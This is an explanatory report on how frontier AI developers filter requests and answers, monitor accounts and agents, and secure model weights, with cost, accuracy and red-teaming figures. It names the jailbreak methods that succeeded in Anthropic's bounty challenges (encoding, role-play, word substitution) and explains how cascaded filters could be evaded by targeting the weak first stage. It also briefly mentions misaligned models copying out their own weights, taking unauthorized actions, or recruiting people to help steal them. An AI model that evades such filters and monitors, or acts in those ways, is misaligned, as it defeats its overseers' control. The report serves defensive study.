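# Low-cost safeguards for frontier AI: input and output filters, model weight security, and the evidence on their effect

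## What are the low-cost safeguards, and what are they meant to prevent?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, usually keep them on computers they own or rent rather than giving users a copy. People send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer check who is asking, read the request and the answer, and guard the files that make up the model. These safeguards, at least in their simpler forms, cost little compared with training and running the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview by an industry body of frontier developers, covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with advanced cyber attacks, and AI systems that act dangerously on their own.

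### The path from request to answer

A user signs up for an account, and each later request reaches the developer's servers under that account. The servers hold a copy of the model in memory. The model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer fixed during training. The servers run the request through these numbers and produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the first lines can appear on the user's screen before the rest is finished. An agent, meaning a model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line, repeats this process many times for a single task, because each command returns a result that becomes new input. The weights are also kept in storage, where some of the developer's staff and systems need access to them.

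Verified access works at the account level. The developer checks a user's identity and purpose, then relaxes some restrictions for that user. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a medical researcher who is allowed to discuss the characteristics of pathogens for vaccine work.

The input filter comes next and checks the request before or while the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, often token by token as it appears. Both are usually classifiers, programs that score text for harmfulness. In the design in Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the output filter stops many common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the input filter blocks requests that try to defeat the output filter.

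Refusal training adds a safeguard in the model itself, between the input and output filters. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and polite refusals until it declines similar requests on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's current flagship, refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but it still leaves about one in twelve of these requests for the other safeguards to catch.

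Developers monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across exchanges, often after the exchanges have ended. This is meant to catch attackers who split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts. A developer that finds such a pattern can limit or close the accounts involved. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

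Weight security protects the stored model with access controls, isolated machines, and egress limits, which cap how much data can leave those machines. Every other safeguard depends on it, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot filter inputs and outputs or close the thief's account. The thief can then train the model to stop refusing requests, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to do this.

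### Misuse, theft, and agents that overstep

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, sorts dangers by the source of the bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm, while misalignment occurs when the system itself acts harmfully against the developer's intent.

Developers introduced filters, refusal training, account monitoring and verified access to prevent misuse. For cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two scenarios on which its members' policies converge: a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out a whole attack without human help. The first scenario concerns uplift, the amount by which a model raises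 a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Most of these policies do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Cyber requests are also the hardest for filters to judge, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it. Many requests are therefore dual-use, and their wording alone may not reveal their purpose.

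Misalignment became a practical concern for hosted models as they turned into agents. OpenAI now lists two pathways to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. Unauthorized actions are a risk even inside the company, before any customer has access. To guard against them, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway.

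The Forum sorts all such measures into five groups:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data.
- Behavioral alignment shapes how the model responds. Refusal training belongs here.
- Detection and intervention takes in input and output filters, monitoring and human review.
- Access control covers verified access, gradual release, and limits on what an agent may touch.
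- Supporting ecosystem measures help outsiders defend themselves, for example through shared threat reports.

None of the groups includes weight security, because the Forum left organizational security out of the overview's scope. The groups cover what member companies do or are researching, and they are not ranked by effect.

### One safeguard, several risks

One argument for these safeguards is that a single one can reduce the likelihood or severity of several risks at once. For example, a developer that filters answers about biological weapons needs a way to produce training data, a point on the servers where a classifier can interrupt an answer, and people to handle the alerts. Once these are in place, adding a second classifier for cyber attacks, or a third to monitor an agent's commands, takes little extra work. The Frontier Model Forum treats detection as a tool against both misuse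 and misalignment, and Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access control in their defenses against both. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider.

Weight security also serves two purposes, hindering both an outside thief and a model that might copy itself out. Shah and colleagues mention a combination of the two threats, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help remove its weights. Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the severity of harm rather than its likelihood. If every other safeguard fails, the damage is limited to what the agent could access.

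The argument holds for the shared machinery but is weaker for accuracy. A classifier that recognizes questions about pathogens won't necessarily recognize an agent probing a network, so each risk needs its own training data and tests. Shared machinery can also fail for every risk at once, as it would if someone stole the weights.

### How a filter errs

A classifier gives each text a score, and the filter flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. (This differs from the "capability threshold" in company safety policies, which is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing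 both error rates requires a better classifier.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a very low false positive rate can flag more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter misses 10% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would catch 90 harmful exchanges and flag about 500 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be false.

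Error rates on a fixed set of texts are a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists someone trying to get past it. To test that, developers use red-teaming, in which they have people or programs attack the safeguard and record how far they get and how much work it takes. Real attackers may put in more effort than the testers, so Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defenses. They also acknowledge that red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

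### Four kinds of cost

"Low-cost" covers four separate things: the extra computing for each request, the extra time a user waits, the harmless requests that go unanswered, and the work of staff and engineers. A safeguard can be cheap on one count and expensive on another. In rough terms:

| Safeguard | Computing | Delay | Harmless requests refused | Staff and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None per request | None | Some | Moderate, again for each model |
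| Input and output filters | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Few on ordinary traffic, more near forbidden topics | Moderate |
| Account monitoring | Low | None if done afterwards | Few directly | High where people review cases |
| Monitoring of agents | High | Occasional pauses | Some legitimate tasks stopped | High |
| Verified access | Almost none | A wait for approval | Some dual-use requests from unverified users | Moderate |
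| Weight security | Low | None for users | None | High, and very high at the top end |

The computing cost of filters varies widely. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) puts the cost of running a simple statistical classifier on an ordinary rented processor at $0.17 per million requests, or about three milliseconds of machine time each. A classifier built on a small language model costs about 80 times as much. But light filters can perform much worse on material unlike their training data. One two-stage design in the same paper scored 0.91 out of 1 on familiar material and only 0.48 to 0.57 on unfamiliar material.

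According to Anthropic's own figures, collected in *Exstill* (2026), the first version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a frontier model, and the next version added about 1%. Monitoring agents, by contrast, is hard to call low-cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI has since extended such monitoring to all tool use by Astra's outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

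Delay depends mostly on how much text the safeguard generates. In the experimental system described in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), checking the request took 11 to 15 milliseconds, while using a language model to judge the answer took about a second. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two guard models of equal size. The one that writes out its reasoning takes 792 milliseconds, while the one that reasons internally takes 57 and is slightly more accurate. A developer can also let the check finish after the answer is sent, which *Exstill* says OpenAI sometimes does. This avoids making the user wait for the check, but the user may read a harmful passage before it is flagged.

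False refusals are harder to measure, since the rate depends on which harmless requests are tested. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever layer caused it. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless test prompts. Adding either a guard model or a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text, raised this to 26. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer system refused only 0.05% of requests in real traffic. The systems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since most everyday requests are far from any forbidden topic.

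Published cost figures capture staff time least well. The Frontier Model Forum ranks the options only qualitatively. Prompting an existing language model to act as a classifier is easy to set up but expensive to run at scale. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to develop but is cheaper to run. A probe is cheaper still but generally needs retraining for each new model version. Human review handles ambiguous cases well but scales badly. At OpenAI, the most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

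Nearly all the cost of weight security falls under this heading too. Limiting direct access to a few people means building interfaces that let everyone else still do their work. Basic precautions are affordable, but protection against the best-equipped thieves is expensive. OpenAI says that its recent hardening of its research computers, which is closely related work, brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

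### What experts expected in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of these figures, surveyed specialists on which measures they thought would work. Of the 303 people invited, 76 rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. The three highest-rated measures were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% of the experts agreed would be effective, depending on the risk; risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86%); and third-party audits before deployment (62% to 87%).

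Input and output filtering was among the eight priority measures, with 51% to 84% agreement, and 98% of the experts considered it technically feasible. They commented that filters suit CBRN and cyber risks, where harmful content can be defined fairly clearly, much better than bias or threats to democracy, a distinction that still seems right. Several expected filters to stop average users better than determined ones. Advanced information security, the survey's term for protecting weights, received mixed ratings. One respondent called it a "no-brainer", another called it a "bare minimum" that would do little to advance safety, and a third pointed out that there was no precedent for the theft of such a model. Identity checks on users scored relatively low, and 9% of the experts thought them infeasible, the highest share for any measure.

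These survey results don't measure the safeguards' effects. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, and the survey did not fully account for costs. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the people who would have to build the filters were underrepresented. The survey ran in August 2024, months before Anthropic published its first classifier results. Uuk and colleagues called for evidence on changes in incident rates, implementation costs and concrete safety outcomes.

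## How does a filter decide what to block?

The experts surveyed in 2024 thought filters suited chemical and biological risks because people can define harmful content in those areas fairly clearly. A developer still has to turn that definition into something a program can apply to each text. They can write a list of words, collect labeled examples for a program to learn from, or give a language model rules in plain language.

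### From word lists to models that follow instructions

The simplest filters match words and patterns. For example, a developer lists the names of dangerous agents, and the filter flags any text that contains one. Such rules run almost instantly, and anyone can check why a text matched. But they recognize only exact strings. A student who asks which treaty bans a nerve agent triggers the same rule as someone who asks how to make it, while a request in another language may pass. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists keyword detection among the methods for automated monitoring, and warns that such monitoring may block many legitimate scientific questions.

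A small text classifier learns from labeled examples instead. In a common design, training gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if it appears more often in harmful examples and negative if it appears more often in harmless ones. The filter adds up the weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score reflects the text's overall vocabulary, so a single alarming word no longer decides the result. But it reflects little of what the text asks for, and its accuracy depends heavily on new texts resembling the training examples. The light two-stage design described earlier had this problem.

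Guard models are language models, usually smaller than the model they protect, that developers fine-tune (train further) on labeled texts to estimate the probability that a text is harmful. Because they have already learned language in general, they can recognize a forbidden topic in a paraphrase or translation, and often when it is thinly disguised. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a guard model may misinterpret the policy behind its training, may have its own vulnerabilities, and delays the answer. Changing the policy also requires more training.

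The developer can avoid that training by giving a general-purpose model the policy and the text and asking whether to block it. This kind of filter can weigh context and apply rules for which nobody has collected examples, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. It is the most flexible of the four, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic compared fine-tuned classifiers built on a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three ways of prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet: instructions alone, instructions with room to reason first, and instructions with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run. Anthropic attributes this to fine-tuning, which lets a developer train away each weakness that testers find. However,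 Anthropic developed the winning method itself, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

These filters can detect only what is in the text they process, so account monitoring is needed to catch a harmful project split across many exchanges.

### Turning a written policy into training data

Anthropic's method begins with what the company calls a constitution, a written list of content the filter should block and content it should allow. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not mustard gas.

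In the version for chemical weapons, the short harmful list covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention) and about evading controls on buying restricted chemicals. The much longer harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, from cooking to high-school laboratory work. It also includes harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as ransomware and fake IDs, because this classifier isn't supposed to catch them. Some entries use words from the harmful list in innocent contexts, such as purifying natural gas or developing "release systems" for a computer program, presumably so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to the words alone.

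Anthropic found that the filter became less robust without the harmless list, probably because a classifier that mistakes many harmless texts for harmful ones needs a higher threshold and so misses more real attacks.

Anthropic then generates the training examples with a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to assist users but not to refuse them. The model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any answers that are refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. The helpful-only model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including some that span a long conversation. Poor examples can make the classifier worse, so Anthropic recommends checking that each invented attack gets a harmful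 answer from an unguarded model. Outside contractors supplied another pool of harmless requests, which did not include customers' conversations.

This method lets a developer update a filter quickly. Real examples of people asking how to make nerve agents are rare and slow to collect by hand, but a developer that discovers a gap can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

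The input classifier reads the whole request, inside a template that describes the task, and predicts a single token as its verdict. Classifying outputs is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic therefore adds a small layer to a language model to produce a new score after every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

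Each training answer has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimizes this quantity:

loss = *λ* × (next-token loss) + the sum, over every position *t* from 1 to *T*, of BCE(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated probability of harm after token *t*, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The next-token loss helps the model keep its ability to predict ordinary text, and *λ* sets the weight of that loss. Every token at which the estimate is still wrong adds to the total loss, so training favors classifiers whose estimates become accurate early.

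Anthropic changes the meaning of *p<sub>t</sub>* as training goes on. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the raw score at token *t*, then

*p<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *ω*) × *s<sub>t</sub>* + *ω* × (the highest raw score up to *t*)

where *ω* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the raw score keeps the early stages stable. Using the highest score so far matches what happens in service, where one high score ends the answer and a lower score later on can't undo that.

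Blocking an answer does little good if the user has already read the dangerous part. To check for this, Anthropic took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and looked at those that only the output classifier had blocked. It cut each one off at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold, then had a language model judge the text up to that point. The model judged that text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

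The output classifier receives only the answer, so it could miss harmful content written in a prearranged code. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code. The company's 2026 successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, includes an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together.

Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without flagging too many harmless texts. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the share flagged could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the share an unguarded system refused. On single WildChat questions, the filters could flag at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the limit was 5 percentage points above the unguarded system's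 refusal rate.

### What the 2025 system achieved

The best-known results of this work come from two different systems, and readers can easily attribute one system's results to the other.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden field | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active human testers | About 10,000 generated prompts |
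| Result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on real traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Extra computing | High, without a published figure | 23.7% |

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to jailbreak the prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one way of prompting that would get all ten answered. It also told them how the system was built and, after a first submission, which of their answers had been good enough. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so it used the more cautious figure of "over 3,000" in its headline.

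None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all of their reports. One report's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

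The filter refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend than one a company could sell, so this test can't show that a usable filter would have held up as well. But the successes also overstate how much the testers extracted. In many of the best-scoring reports, testers exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was barely harmful or by drawing out very long answers that collected points because of their length.

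Anthropic also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a successful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered that rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier too lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filter.

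To relate these results to real harm, Anthropic used a simple model of a weapons project in which every step must succeed. It assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one, and that an attacker as good as the best tester gets detailed answers to 60% of questions and partial answers to the rest. Each step then succeeds 77% of the time instead of 95%, and the chance of finishing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude (these figures give a factor of about 36,000) and stresses that the model is only an illustration.

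The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the number of steps. With five steps instead of 50, the chance of success falls by less than a factor of three under the same assumptions. The model also treats each step as a single independent try, while a real person could ask again or look elsewhere. It does explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because finding a new trick at every step takes much longer than reusing one that always works.

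The improved version had much smaller drawbacks, but its 4.4% attack success rate was measured on a fixed set of automated attacks. Anthropic built these by combining published jailbreak techniques with others from its own testing. It set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, and the system blocked over 95% of those too. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

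The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, which is not a statistically significant difference. Refusals rose more noticeably on harmless questions about chemistry. An improved version trained for the broader CBRN field, closer to what the human testers had attacked, wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Anthropic calculated the 23.7% cost figure from token counts and its own list prices and did not measure machine time. In the conversations it sampled, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer was 607, so about 97% of the text the two classifiers read was input, which makes input the first place to look for savings.

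### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. The successful approaches included encoding the text, role-play and replacing revealing words with harmless ones. Anthropic, which announced prizes only on the third day, paid the four a total of $55,000.

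Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack, and that seems right in two respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have retrained the classifiers on the attacks that worked. But a real attacker would have more than a week. The filter seems to have made a universal jailbreak difficult but not impossible, at least for skilled people working against a fixed target. Later tests by outside groups give a better idea of how much effort a jailbreak takes.

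### OpenAI's topic check and reasoning check

Anthropic's classifiers judge harmfulness in one step. OpenAI uses two steps for biology and chemistry, and the same structure for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current design. A fast classifier scans every conversation, checking only whether it concerns the relevant field. Most conversations don't, and are not checked further. When one does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies which category of a written threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

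It is fairly easy to tell whether a text concerns virology but hard to judge whether a virology answer would help someone build a weapon, so OpenAI uses its expensive reasoning model only for the second question. If the topic check flags a harmless text, the only consequence is a second check. The topic check is the weak point, because the reasoning model never receives a harmful text that the topic check misses. OpenAI reduces this risk by running more than one topic classifier and sending a text onward if any of them flags it. At least one works from the model's internal activations, like the probes mentioned earlier. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it should continue.

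The taxonomy covers much more than explicit requests for weapons. OpenAI also restricts help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin, unless the user is in its vetted-access program for biology. It trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

There is less public evidence about the two-stage filter's accuracy. OpenAI tests it on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want it to catch, and synthetic examples. It says that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the full set of safeguards. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of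 the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, so the improvement seems to come at least partly from a stricter boundary. The test doesn't separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals, and it counts evasive answers as refusals.

The approach goes back to mid-2025. OpenAI first treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy calls for such safeguards, and the *GPT-5 System Card* treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. OpenAI's launch statement for ChatGPT agent, quoted in the commentary *GPT Agent is standing by*, promised "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors". OpenAI reported a score of 84% for the agent's monitor on one test set, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review that considered the safeguards moderately robust but expected sophisticated users to do better against them.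 That score is similar to SecureBio's, but the two come from different tests and can't be compared to measure progress.

### Why most flags are false

In the earlier example, 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, and only about 15% of the flags were correct. If just 10 of the million are harmful, the same filter catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or about 500 exchanges. Under 2% of the flags are then correct, although the filter is as good as before.

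In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, from 0.05% to about 0.0009%. The formula also shows why results on test sets can mislead. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the same filter would catch about 900 harmful texts and raise perhaps one false alarm, so nearly every flag would be correct. Nobody knows the value of *h* for a real service, and it probably differs a lot between a general chatbot and a tool for biologists.

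The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with a flagged exchange. Blocking a single answer is a mild response. In the example, one harmless exchange in 2,000 goes unanswered, and most of those users can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A developer can reasonably accept 500 such refusals to stop nine harmful answers if those nine could contribute to a weapon. But the false alarms mostly affect people who work on subjects close to the forbidden one.

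Human review of every raw flag is harder to justify. At ten minutes per case, the 509 flags take about 85 hours, or more than nine hours for every harmful exchange found. If a second automatic check first dismisses 98% of the false alarms and confirms eight of the nine true ones, reviewers receive about 18 cases, nearly half of them real. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first's false alarms.

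Banning an account after one flag would be indefensible at these rates, since it could shut out 500 innocent users along with nine who may not be innocent. Waiting for repeated flags wouldn't fully solve this, because false alarms don't occur at random. A virologist may ask borderline questions every working day and collect flags about as fast as someone with bad intentions. If false alarms were random, a user with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

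OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same knowledge serves both defense and attack. It may send accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who can look for signs of intent or a pattern of escalation. OpenAI can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access or restrict certain capabilities. In more worrying cases, it suspends or bans accounts. A business that serves its own customers with OpenAI's model can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the whole business.

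## How did filtering become cheap enough to run on all traffic?

A second automatic check reduces the work for human reviewers, and it can also save computing. If a program that uses little computing screens all traffic first, the developer needs to run a more demanding classifier on only a small part of it. Anthropic built the successor to its 2025 filter around this idea and described it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, released in January 2026 and later presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The roughly 1% of added computing mentioned earlier is the estimate for Claude Opus 4 in *next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for a general audience. Anthropic first increased the filter's computing to close a gap that testers had found, and then reduced it.

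### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 filter judged requests and answers separately, so a harmful exchange could get through if neither part looked harmful on its own. Anthropic addressed this with the exchange classifier, which reads both together. It checks the request first. Then, while the model writes, it reads the answer in small batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation as context. The servers store the results of processing earlier text, so they don't reprocess a long request for every batch. Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

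Anthropic tested the change through a bounty program similar to the one for the 2025 prototype. Participants looked for a single method to get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a method worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on a version of the older design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four methods worked on all eight questions against the older design, and testers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

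The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive than the older design because it used a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything, while the older design used a smaller model to read the answers.

### What a cascade saves

OpenAI's two-step check is a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected the great majority of negative examples.

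A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, as in OpenAI's design. Anthropic could therefore use a weaker model for the first stage and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming data.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025 that prepared the way for the new system, give a simple formula for the average cost:

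cost per exchange = cost of the first stage + *f* × cost of the second stage

Here *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total cost. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

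According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from more efficient processing and a newer second-stage model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which together cut the cost by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the arithmetic above implies, although rounding in the published figures could explain much of the difference.

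Most of the remaining cost comes from the first stage. By the same formula, halving the share passed on would lower the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while a first stage that cost nothing would lower it to 0.10.

In this cascade, as in OpenAI's, an attacker may need to defeat only the first stage. The formula doesn't capture this weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues warned about. In their tests, some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first screened out many of the second's false alarms. But they measured this on a fixed set of texts, and an attacker who can look for texts that the weak first stage reliably misses might reverse the result.

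*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) proposes a more careful rule for choosing which traffic to pass to the expensive classifier. A developer can set a budget for that classifier and get the best accuracy within it, or set a target accuracy and use as few expensive checks as possible to reach it. Statistical guarantees of this kind normally assume that new traffic resembles the traffic used to set the rule, but attackers have an incentive to send different traffic.

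### Why a probe costs almost nothing

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are the model's activations, and the servers normally discard them once the next layers have used them. A probe reuses them. It multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

*z<sub>t</sub>* = *W* · *ψ<sub>t</sub>* + *b*

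*p<sub>t</sub>* = *σ*(*z<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *ψ<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the matching list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function *σ* converts the raw score *z<sub>t</sub>* into a probability of harm. Anthropic joins the activations from all the model's layers into one list, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

Each activation takes one multiplication and one addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, for which the total is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The first term in the cascade formula therefore becomes negligible.

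This saving in compute is available only to whoever runs the guarded model. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that it no longer applies when someone has to run a large model over a finished text just to obtain its activations. A company that sells filters for other companies' models, and receives only the text, would have to do this.

#### Smoothing the scores

Since one high score is enough to stop an answer, a single odd token could block a harmless text. To prevent this, Anthropic trains the probe on the average of the 16 most recent scores:

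*m<sub>t</sub>* = (*z<sub>t</sub>* + *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*t*−15</sub>) / 16

The average is high only if the probe detects signs of harm over a stretch of text. Among the window lengths Anthropic tried, about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows did worse. The deployed system uses a running average in which older scores gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

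Averaging over neighboring tokens should also soften the effect of typos on a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo shifts the activations sharply at the affected token, but that the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow. The study didn't test Anthropic's probe.

#### Deciding which tokens count in training

As in the 2025 training, each example has a single label, *y*, for the whole text. But a harmful answer may begin with several sentences that could just as well begin a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would penalize the probe for giving those sentences a low score whenever the text later turned harmful, and would push its estimate for them toward 0.5. Anthropic avoids this by weighting the tokens:

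loss = the sum, over every position *t* from 16 onward, of *w<sub>t</sub>* × BCE(*y*, *σ*(*m<sub>t</sub>*))

*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*m<sub>t</sub>* / *τ*) / (the sum of exp(*m<sub>s</sub>* / *τ*) over all positions *s* from 16 onward)

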